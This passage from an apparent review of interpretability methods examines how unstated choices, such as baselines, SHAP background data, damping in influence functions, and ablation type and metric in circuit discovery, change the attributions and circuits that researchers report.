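For images, the attribution also depends on how the colour channels are combined. A colour pixel has three scores, one each for red, green and blue. If they are 2, −2 and 0, their sum is 0 but the sum of their absolute values is 4, so the choice determines whether the pixel appears irrelevant or important. Taking absolute values can also hide a finding that depends on sign. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues saw positive scores around the edges of lesions and negative scores inside them, and concluded that the network focuses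 on the boundary. A map of absolute values would have shown the lesions as solid blobs.

They drew that map by laying green and red over a grey photograph. For their object-recognition examples, they instead multiplied the original pixels by the scores, which keeps dark areas dark whatever their scores. Neither style is wrong, but two published maps may look different because of how they were drawn rather than because their scores differ.

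### The same method in two libraries

In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) compared implementations of integrated gradients. They trained a network to recognise right bundle branch block, a heart-conduction fault, from electrocardiograms. It was right on 97% of test records. They then ran the method on all 443 test records with two packages, one built on the Captum library and the other on Zennit. Both runs used a zero baseline and 50 steps.

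The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of −0.14, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. None of the 443 records reached 0.5. But four other methods gave identical results in both packages once their settings matched.

Peter and colleagues don't trace the cause. A different summation rule probably wouldn't produce a negative correlation at 50 steps, but a different treatment of signs or of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ could. The fault might also lie in the packages around Captum and Zennit. Comparing each set of scores with its required total would have narrowed down the possible causes. In an example they plot, only the Zennit version highlighted the M-shaped wave that doctors look for in this condition. A cardiologist would find the Zennit version more convincing, but this doesn't show which calculation was correct, because the network may rely on something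 else.

### Shapley values and the meaning of "absent"

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a cost or a gain among players. In attribution the players are input features. Start with no features known, add them one at a time, and record how much each one changes the model's output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

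$N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. In the earlier example, $x_1 x_2$, the baseline (1, 0) now stands in for unknown values. If $x_1$ comes first, it adds 0 and $x_2$ then adds 6. If $x_2$ comes first, it adds 3 and $x_1$ then adds 3. The averages are 1.5 for $x_1$ and 4.5 for $x_2$, the same as for integrated gradients.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can divide credit differently. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues write that it is "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

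People often justify Shapley values by a theorem that they are the only scores with certain desirable properties. The theorem applies once $v$ is fixed, and a model doesn't come with a $v$. Most models can't run with an input missing, so someone has to decide what to put in its place. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several answers. The two that matter most in practice are

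$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{N \setminus S})].$$

The conditional version averages over examples that share the known values. The interventional version keeps the known values and fills in the rest from randomly chosen examples, whether or not the combination makes sense.

One of their examples shows how much the interventional and conditional versions can differ. A model computes $y^2$ and ignores its other input, $x$. Nearly all the data, written as $(x, y)$, are (1, 1) and (1, 2) in equal amounts, with a very rare (5, 5). The average output is about 2.5. At (5, 5) the output is 25, so the difference of 22.5 is divided between the inputs. The interventional version gives all of it to $y$. The conditional version gives $x$ and $y$ 11.25 each, because anyone who learns that $x$ is 5 can infer that $y$ is 5 too.

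The same thing happens on real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of the ten available features, and the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven. When measurements are so precise that no value occurs twice, any single feature identifies the patient, and the conditional version gives every feature the same score whatever the model does. Treating nearby values as equal helps, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal.

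For a linear model, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the interventional score as $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the feature's coefficient times its value minus its average. An unused feature has a coefficient of zero, so it scores zero. But the average comes from a background dataset, so the choice of dataset can change the score. With a coefficient of 2 and a value of 10, the score is 4 if the background average is 8 and −2 if it is 11.

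The interventional version is better for checking whether a lending model uses an applicant's sex, because the conditional version can assign importance to a feature the model never uses. However, the interventional version may feed the model impossible inputs, such as a two-metre adult who weighs 20 kilograms, and the model's behaviour on them may mean little. The conditional version avoids many such inputs and is better for finding out what a feature reveals about the prediction. Authors can report either one as "SHAP values", named after the best-known method and library.

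### What SHAP does by default

In SHAP, leaving out the background data can change which definition of feature attribution is used. According to the documentation for SHAP's *TreeExplainer*, which explains tree-based models, the default setting is "auto". This setting computes interventional values if the user supplies background data. Otherwise, it follows the branches of the trees and weights each branch by how many training examples went down it. Version 0.47, released in March 2025, introduced "auto" and made it the default in place of "interventional". The *TreeExplainer* in shapiq, a different library, follows the branches by default.

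Sundararajan and Najmi could not tell from the original paper what the branch-following mode assumed about the data. Scott Lundberg, SHAP's creator, told them by email that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

The scale of the scores also depends on the model. By default, SHAP explains log-odds for a two-class XGBoost model and probabilities for a scikit-learn random forest. Comparing the size of these SHAP values across the two models therefore mixes units. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) treats the log-odds, the probability and the final yes-or-no decision of a single model as three separate things to explain. Explaining XGBoost probabilities with TreeExplainer requires the interventional mode, so changing the units can also change how the SHAP values are defined.

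The software version can also change an attribution. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) record that version 0.47.1 corrected wrong values for missing data in some tree models. Version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, began logging a message when the library uses only a sample of the background data it receives.

Randomly sampling the background rows can change a SHAP explanation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeatedly drew 100 background rows, the number SHAP's tutorials commonly use, and explained the same predictions each time. In one example, where a model refused a loan, one run listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons. Another run, with the same model and applicant, listed savings, the current account and credit history. Explanations also varied for predictions the model made with high confidence. The numerical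 distance between two explanations often looked small even when the top features had changed.

Summarising the background data into clusters made the runs more consistent, but the results could differ sharply from those with the full training set. Hwang and colleagues also found that the random seed for choosing feature combinations had no effect in their setting. They therefore don't attribute all the variation to the background rows.

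Other evidence on background data is mixed. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) took one sample from each of four time-series datasets and changed only the background set, ten times. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, was the most sensitive of the methods compared. But *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement substitute, found almost no difference between 150 and 200 background rows. It averaged scores over a test set, which cancels much of the noise in individual explanations. A dataset's feature ranking can therefore be stable even when the explanations for individual samples change with the background data.

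### LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a network's prediction by running the network on altered copies of the input and fitting a weighted linear model to the outputs. Copies closer to the original get more weight, and a setting called the kernel width determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Suppose LIME explains the earlier function, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, at $x = 2$. The copies are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each has weight $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is its distance from 2 and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. With $\sigma = 1$ the fitted slope is 0.04, so $x$ seems almost irrelevant. With $\sigma = 4$ the slope is 0.19. Both fits are correct. Sundararajan and colleagues point out more generally that nothing guarantees LIME's local region will reach beyond the flat part of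 a function.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass credit back from the output through the network, layer by layer. At each nonlinear step, they replace the gradient with a ratio of finite changes. This avoids the problem of zero gradients in flat regions, but two networks that compute the same function can then get different scores if they are built differently.

Sundararajan and colleagues use two small networks to show that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for the same function. Let $[z]$ be $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One network computes $\bigl[[x_1] - 1 - [x_2]\bigr]$ and the other $\bigl[[x_1 - 1] - [x_2]\bigr]$. They give the same output for every input. The baseline is (0, 0), where both output 0, and the input is (3, 1), where both output 1. Between the baseline and the input, the quantity inside the first network's outer brackets goes from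 −1 to 1 while the output goes from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves the credit passing through and gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In the second network, the inner quantity goes from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT doesn't halve the credit and gives 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

Marco Ancona and colleagues showed in 2018 that programmers can implement one common rule from each method by overriding the gradient of the nonlinear steps. Both methods have other rules that this shortcut doesn't cover. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) left DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule out of its comparison because the only available code needed TensorFlow 1, an obsolete version of a machine-learning library. Researchers who report using DeepLIFT have often used whichever rule their library provides.

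*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that much of the disagreement between feature-attribution methods comes from their baselines, some of them hidden inside the methods, so the methods measure different things.

### The dispute over sanity checks

None of this shows whether an attribution map reflects what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing this by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. If the map looks the same, it can't depend on anything the network learned. They randomised all the weights at once, then cumulatively from the output layer down, then one layer at a time with the others left trained. In another version, they retrained the network on shuffled labels.

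Some popular methods failed because their maps hardly responded to the network's weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, names guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and the related guided Grad-CAM. An edge detector can produce a convincing outline of a bird even though its output doesn't depend on the network's weights.

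Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly replied in 2018 to an early version of the work, which had also criticised integrated gradients. They traced that result to two choices in the analysis, ignoring the signs of the scores and including pixels that score zero because they match the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero for any network, trained or random, so a picture with a large black background is bound to produce similar maps. After correcting for both choices, they found no correlation between the maps of trained and random networks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) dropped the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT then both responded to randomised weights.

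Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the task because, in an ordinary photograph of one object, a trained network's saliency map and an edge detector will both highlight the object. They built images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. A good map should highlight a different object for each network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. Yona and Greenfeld still accept the principle that a map should depend on the model.

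Alexander Binder and colleagues (2023) criticised the test. When an experimenter randomises a network from the output downwards, the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the procedure. Features that were strongly active there tend to keep dominating the output, so even a perfect map should change only partly. Binder and colleagues also showed that uninformative maps can easily score well. Anna Hedström and colleagues (2024) proposed fixes, including one that measures how much more complex a map becomes after full randomisation instead of how similar it is to the original.

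The choice of similarity measure also affects the result. When *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the sanity check to a new image model, the maps before and after randomisation were more alike by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. A map that doesn't depend on the weights is useless for finding out what a network learned, but a report that a method failed the check is informative only if it also states the task, the treatment of signs, the order of randomisation and the similarity measure. Passing is even weaker evidence, because a noisy map can pass.

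### Dead salmons

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain appeared to respond, because the researchers had tested so many locations without correcting for the number of tests that some were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, and it extends the random-network test beyond attribution maps.

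The paper's own experiments concern probes, simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, and researchers usually compare its accuracy with guessing. The paper instead compares it with the same probe's accuracy on 100 randomly initialised copies of the network. If $b$ of $B$ random copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. With 100 copies, the p-value can't go below about 0.01.

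One experiment probed BERT, an early language model, for whether a film review is positive. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than random networks. Random networks can do well on this task because they still turn different words into different vectors, and the words in a review are strong clues to whether it is positive. For parts of speech, only the trained model's middle layers beat the random networks.

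Another experiment revisited a claim that language models represent geography. A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small model. This time the random copies kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. In the random copies, this fell to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained model's last layers explained far more. The finding therefore held, but much of the location information the probe used was already in the word vectors.

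The paper relies on earlier studies for sparse autoencoders (which rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned directions), circuit searches and other causal analyses. Those studies got plausible explanations from random networks, but the paper runs no new tests of these methods, so its case is strongest for probes.

Researchers have to choose how to construct the random network. Randomising everything shows whether training made a difference, while randomising everything except the word vectors shows whether the later layers added anything. The paper also lists options such as shuffling the labels or using a partly trained model, and recommends that researchers report which one they used.

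### Which training examples mattered?

Training-data attribution asks how a prediction would change if the model had learned from slightly different examples. The direct way to find out is to remove an example and train again, which is too expensive to do for each one. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the answer from a single trained model. In the notation of Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, the score of training example $z_i$ for test example $z'$ is

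$$\tau(z', z_i) = -\nabla_\theta f(z', \theta)^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta).$$

The gradient on the right shows how the training example pushes on the weights $\theta$, and the one on the left shows how the output for the test example changes with the weights. Between them is the inverse of the Hessian $H$, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse converts the push into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less.

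A neural network's loss is almost flat in many directions, and $H$ may have no inverse. Researchers therefore add a damping term, $\lambda$ times the identity matrix $I$. This term can reverse a ranking, even though it looks like a numerical precaution. A model might have two weights, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and a test gradient of (−1, −1). Example A has the gradient (1, 0) and example B has (0, 0.1).

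| Damping $\lambda$ | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 9.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

With little damping, B is ten times as influential as A, because B pushes the parameters in a direction where the loss has little curvature. Heavy damping reverses the ranking, making A five times as influential as B.

Early work by Samyadeep Basu and colleagues, as summarised by Wang, Deng and colleagues, found that influence functions have larger errors when a network is deep or trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Jacob Epifano and colleagues re-examined those experiments in 2023 and concluded that the procedures used to check the scores may have made influence functions look fragile. These procedures retrain the network without one example, and the retrained network can differ for reasons unrelated to that example.

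In 2022, Juhan Bae and colleagues found that influence functions match retraining poorly but closely match another procedure. It starts from the trained weights and changes the importance of one example, while penalising changes to the model's other predictions and to the weights. The damping term $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on changing the weights. If the scores measure the effect of this procedure, as they suggested, then two people who use different values of $\lambda$ are measuring different things, as are two people who use different background data in SHAP.

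Wang, Deng and colleagues measured how much such settings matter. They retrained models on random subsets of the training data and recorded each model's output for a test example. They added up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset and computed the rank correlation between these totals and the recorded outputs. A method that predicts the effect of changing the data gets a high correlation. They tested six methods or variants on two image tasks and one language task, with 50 retrained models for each experiment.

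Most of the methods were sensitive to at least one setting. For one version of influence functions, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the correlation. Results also depended on when the researcher saved the model during training, although few papers discuss this. Scores from the fifth pass through the data were the best for a small digit-recognition network but poor for a larger image network. More training sometimes made the scores worse, and Wang, Deng and colleagues don't explain why.

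Settings can also interact. TRAK, a faster relative of influence functions, compresses gradients to fewer dimensions. Its developers were surprised to find that keeping more dimensions could give worse results. Wang, Deng and colleagues reproduced this with low damping, but found that more dimensions gave better results when damping was well chosen. The surprising result came from varying the number of dimensions while holding damping fixed.

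Published rankings of attribution methods are open to doubt because benchmarks largely reuse the settings from each method's original paper. A method may rank first only because those settings happen to suit the benchmark. Tuning every method would be fairer, but the usual measures of quality can require retraining the model hundreds or thousands of times. Wang, Deng and colleagues propose a way to choose $\lambda$ without retraining, which worked for several variants of influence functions. Researchers still have to choose the number of dimensions and the point in training themselves.

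## Which unstated choices change the circuit that is found?

Attribution methods score every input or training example. A circuit search also uses scores to decide which components belong in the explanation, so a small change in a score can add or remove a component. Researchers have studied this problem most closely on indirect object identification (IOI), the two-name task in GPT-2 small.

### The published circuit

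One simple way to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to look for the attention heads that carry out this procedure. Their main tool, path patching, changes what a head sends along chosen paths but not along others, which separates the head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

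"Interpretability in the Wild" identifies three heads that directly raise the logit of the right name. These "name movers" act at the last token, give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average, and copy the name they attend to. Four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) reduce the name movers' attention to "John". The S-inhibition heads depend on heads at the second "John" that detect the repetition. Two further heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the right name.

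When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A search that ablates one head at a time could easily miss them, since they don't normally do this copying.

Wang and colleagues' "circuit of 26 heads" also includes every MLP block, because they left all of them running. Ablating all the MLP blocks after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task.

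### Two ways to average

To measure faithfulness, let $G$ be either the full model $M$ or the circuit $C$, which is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. The logit difference on a sentence $x$ is

$$d_G(x) = \text{logit}_G(\text{right name}) - \text{logit}_G(\text{wrong name}).$$

Wang and colleagues average $d_G(x)$ over sentences to get $F(G) = \mathbb{E}[d_G(x)]$ and define faithfulness by the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$. The gap is 0.46 and $F(M)$ is 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the behaviour.

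That percentage depends on when the averaging happens. Here is an invented case with two sentences:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Second sentence | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Mean | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Dividing the two means, 2 by 2.25, gives 89%. Averaging the two percentages gives 137.5%. In symbols, the choice is between

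$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[d_M(x)]} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_C(x)}{d_M(x)}\right].$$

Wang and colleagues used the first formula. Miller and colleagues computed both for the IOI circuit and got substantially higher scores from the second. The second formula can give extreme percentages when the full model barely prefers the right name. If the full model's difference on the second sentence were 0.005, the circuit's difference of 1 would count as 20,000%, and Miller and colleagues found individual sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

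The first formula avoids these outliers, but sentences where the circuit overshoots cancel out sentences where it falls short. The middle half of the per-sentence scores spans up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

A circuit can also score well without being the right one. Wang and colleagues built a cut-down version without the backup and negative heads, and its gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the model and checks that $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ stays small. The difference stayed small when they removed heads at random or one class at a time, but when they searched for the worst set, it reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference.

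### What the search compares

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for the IOI heads again with a simpler method. They patched one head at a time from an ordinary run into a corrupted one, and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

The choice of which words to corrupt greatly affected which components were found. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, but when the first two names were corrupted instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Patching can only reveal components that carry information that differs between the two runs. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes which name is correct but leaves both names in the sentence, while changing the first two names alters the words that the name movers copy.

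The choice of metric can also cause heads to be missed. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" left the original answer with an average probability of only 0.03. Probabilities can't go below zero, so no head could lower this average by more than 0.03, and a head had to lower it by 0.027 to be detected as negative. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022 and was missed. Measuring the logit difference, which has no such limit, revealed both.

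Zhang and Nanda also compared word replacement with random noise, the method Meng and colleagues used to locate facts before they built ROME. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16. With word replacement the peak was hardly visible, and across settings it was two to five times lower. Noise may disturb the model in ways unrelated to the fact. On IOI, it made the name movers split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), which they don't do on ordinary sentences. Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement where possible, but they don't conclude that the results from noise are illusory.

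### Three circuits re-examined

While Zhang and Nanda varied the method for finding a circuit, Miller and colleagues varied the method for testing three published circuits. Among other things, they compared ablating nodes with ablating edges. A node is a whole component, such as an attention head. An edge is the connection between two components, and ablating it changes what the first sends to the second but not what the first sends elsewhere.

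For IOI, the published 87% came from ablating nodes, with means computed from about seven sentences per template and with token positions treated separately. Other choices moved the score:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it substantially.
- Inserting activations from a single three-name sentence instead of a mean (resample ablation) lowered it, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
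- Ablating at every token position, instead of only the positions that the circuit specifies, lowered it.
- Computing the mean from more sentences raised it steadily.

The score was also higher for sentences in which the repeated name came first. Wang and colleagues described the circuit in terms of edges and specific token positions, so the version closest to their hypothesis uses both. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. If Wang and colleagues had seen that number first, they might have looked for missing heads that reduce the preference for the right name.

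The second circuit is in a small four-layer model and fills in the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, who found it, tested it with resample ablation of nodes. When edges were ablated instead, the circuit scored much better under mean ablation than under resample ablation, so a different test could have made them more or less confident. They also specified the token positions at which each head matters. The circuit scored low when restricted to those positions, which suggests that it does important computation at other positions.

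The third circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Accuracy after ablating the whole model depends on the kind of ablation. With mean ablation, the model is right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. Resample ablation inserts activations from an athlete who plays a different sport, so the model gives that sport and is right 0% of the time. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation, but far higher under mean ablation. This doesn't refute the original work, which looked for where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found the full circuit.

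### When the right answer is known

A model whose workings are known might settle such disputes. The tool Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the correct circuit should be whatever the program uses. Miller and colleagues examined a Tracr model that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the position of each token.

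Whether an edge that carries token positions counts as part of the circuit depends on the ablation method. When token positions are the same in every input, resample ablation replaces the signal with an identical one, so the output doesn't change and the edge is left out. Zero ablation removes the signal and breaks the model, so the edge is included.

An earlier benchmark defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, but the three search algorithms it tested used or approximated resample ablation. One of them was ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which works backwards from the output and drops each edge whose ablation barely changes the result. None of the three fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under resample ablation, and had all three algorithms work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.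 The algorithms' imperfect scores on the original benchmark were therefore partly due to the mismatch in ablation method.

The choice of ablation also changes the circuit found for indirect object identification (IOI). With zero ablation, the circuit must include everything the model needs for the task, including whatever makes it output a name at all. Mean ablation over sentences with names preserves that part, so the circuit only has to include what picks the right name. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers can't define the best circuit for a task until they have chosen an ablation and a metric.

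### One task, 15,840 combinations

Most of these comparisons change one or two settings at a time. Mahale's thousands of runs on IOI were a multiverse analysis, which tries every defensible combination of settings and reports the spread of results. Mahale varied the search objective, the ablation, the kind of altered prompt, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt format and the random seed, and registered the plan before running the main analysis.

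Mahale planned to test 18,480 combinations of choices. One search objective crashed every time, and Mahale left it unrepaired because the library was itself being tested, which reduced the total to 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required score, which left 7,561. Mahale discarded 78% of the combinations that used sufficiency, which tests whether the circuit works on its own, but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which tests how much is lost without the circuit. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the surviving circuits instead of the planned 25%.

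Mahale wanted to know whether a company could use a circuit to document an AI system under the European Union's AI Act. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how widely the circuit spreads through the model. If $n_c$ of the $N$ circuits produce statement $c$, the chance that two circuits picked at random produce different statements is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}.$$

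If six of ten circuits lead to one statement and the other four lead to another, this flip rate is 53%. Mahale's 73.2% comes from the same formula. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers (41.1% of circuits), and the next most common attributed it to late layers (28.5%). In the median pair of circuits, 4% of the edges that appeared in either circuit appeared in both.

Agreeing on a single setting in advance would help only a little:

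| What all analysts hold fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt format | 72.3% |
| Kind of altered prompt | 70.9% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

### The effect of circuit size

Analysts choose the settings in the other rows directly, but the circuit size in the last row results from those settings. A third of the circuits had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000.

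The median overlap of 4% depends partly on circuit size. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can overlap by at most 0.1%, even if the larger one contains all of the smaller. Mahale's counts imply that in 47% of pairs one circuit was at least 25 times the size of the other, which limits their overlap to 4% or less. The median is therefore weak evidence of whether the searches found different parts of the model or just stopped at different points.

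Size also explains much of the conflict between early and late layers, which arises when very large circuits are compared with small ones. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the same statement. It must be the one describing early layers and a wide spread, because no other class contains that many circuits, and they make up 87% of that class. But among circuits of equal size, statements based only on the dominant layers still flipped in 27.1% of pairs.

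Mahale also compared the circuits with random sets of edges. Over all sizes together, the random sets were more consistent, with a flip rate of 67.7%, which would suggest that the searches are worse than chance. But a large random set touches nearly every component and always gives the same statement. At fixed size the order reverses, with 27.5% for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random ones. The discovered circuits do carry information. A few sizes show what the averages combine:

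| Edges | Number of circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 200 | 199 | 51.2% | 63.7% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The 27.5% disagreement rate is low partly because the largest circuits never lead to conflicting statements. For same-sized pairs with up to 2,000 edges, the rate is about 45%, which is probably the fairest single figure for how often two analysts would contradict each other about a circuit small enough to be useful. In the middle of the range, comparing against random circuits is of little use because the random circuits can lead to only one statement.

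Which setting appears to matter most depends on whether circuits are compared by size or by the statement. The ablation and the kind of altered prompt together account for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, and the metric for only 0.7%, but the metric has the largest effect on the statement. Fixing the ablation to make circuits structurally alike would therefore leave most of the contradictory statements in place.

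The study covers one model and one task. As of August 2026, Mahale had registered a second test on Pythia-160m but had not yet run it. The settings also come from a single library, so the study did not compare methods that the library lacks.

### Noise in the scores

Even with every setting fixed, the scores vary with the data. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact causal effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on individual inputs. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean, so an edge with an average effect of 0.10 would typically differ from that average by about 0.05 on a given sentence.

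Calculating each edge's effect exactly is too slow for most searches, so they use approximations. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the difference between the clean and altered activations by the gradient of the metric. The standard deviation of EAP scores often exceeded their mean. EAP-IG refines this method by averaging the gradient along a path between the two inputs, as integrated gradients does. The altered prompt serves as the baseline, so choosing it is difficult for the same reason as choosing a baseline for feature attribution.

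To measure how this noise affects circuits, Méloux and colleagues resampled the original dataset 100 times with replacement and ran EAP-IG on each new dataset. Two circuits from the same model and task shared 56% of their edges on average. For IOI, the figure was 67% in GPT-2 small and 39% in Llama 3.2 1B, a newer and larger model. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their results, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small reaches that minimum, with all 100 circuits identical.

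Average overlap was higher with freshly generated datasets, at 79% compared with 56% for resampled ones. This is odd because new samples of the same size should vary about as much as resampled ones. The circuits found with fresh data were also much more faithful. For IOI in Llama 3.2 1B, the circuit and the full model disagreed on 15% of inputs with fresh data and 66% with resampled data. The two sets of data probably differed in some other way, so the 56% figure may overstate how unstable the circuits would be for a researcher with a good dataset.

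Changing the method while keeping the data fixed had larger effects. On a task about comparing years, using the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, one version of EAP-IG produced a circuit with 28 edges and another produced one with 10. The two circuits shared only 8.6% of their edges, but their predictions differed from the full model's at similar rates, on 19% of inputs for the first and 20% for the second.

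### Many circuits, one mechanism?

Two circuits that share few edges and work equally well may be partial descriptions of the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and should continue with D. The rule is always the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands or a mixture of them. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

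In the largest model, most of the difference that made circuits from different bands look specialised came from the search itself. Circuits from different bands shared 37% of their edges on average, and circuits from repeated searches within one band shared only 39%. Makou and colleagues also found that the circuits worked as well on new data from the same band as on the original data, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

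They then took edges that ACDC had selected for only one band and added them to the edges common to all conditions. This raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the edges' own band. If the edges did something special for rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

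To check that their test did not always report a single mechanism, Makou and colleagues also built a case with two. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. The same procedure then found circuits that overlapped little, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

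In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on the two more common bands were right 71.7% of the time on the two rarer ones, while circuits found on the rarer bands were right 92.1% of the time on the more common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. The test also has to be done by edges, because keeping every outgoing connection of the components in the common core raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points and hid how incomplete the core was. On IOI, testing by edges had raised the score, so neither choice is always more lenient.

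Mahale replied to this objection with a measurement. If the IOI circuits all captured one mechanism, they should get the same sentences right and the same ones wrong. Two circuits agreed in this sense on 60.3% of sentences. But some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's kappa was 0.015, which implies an expected agreement of 59.7%, almost the same as the observed agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated and can't be interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

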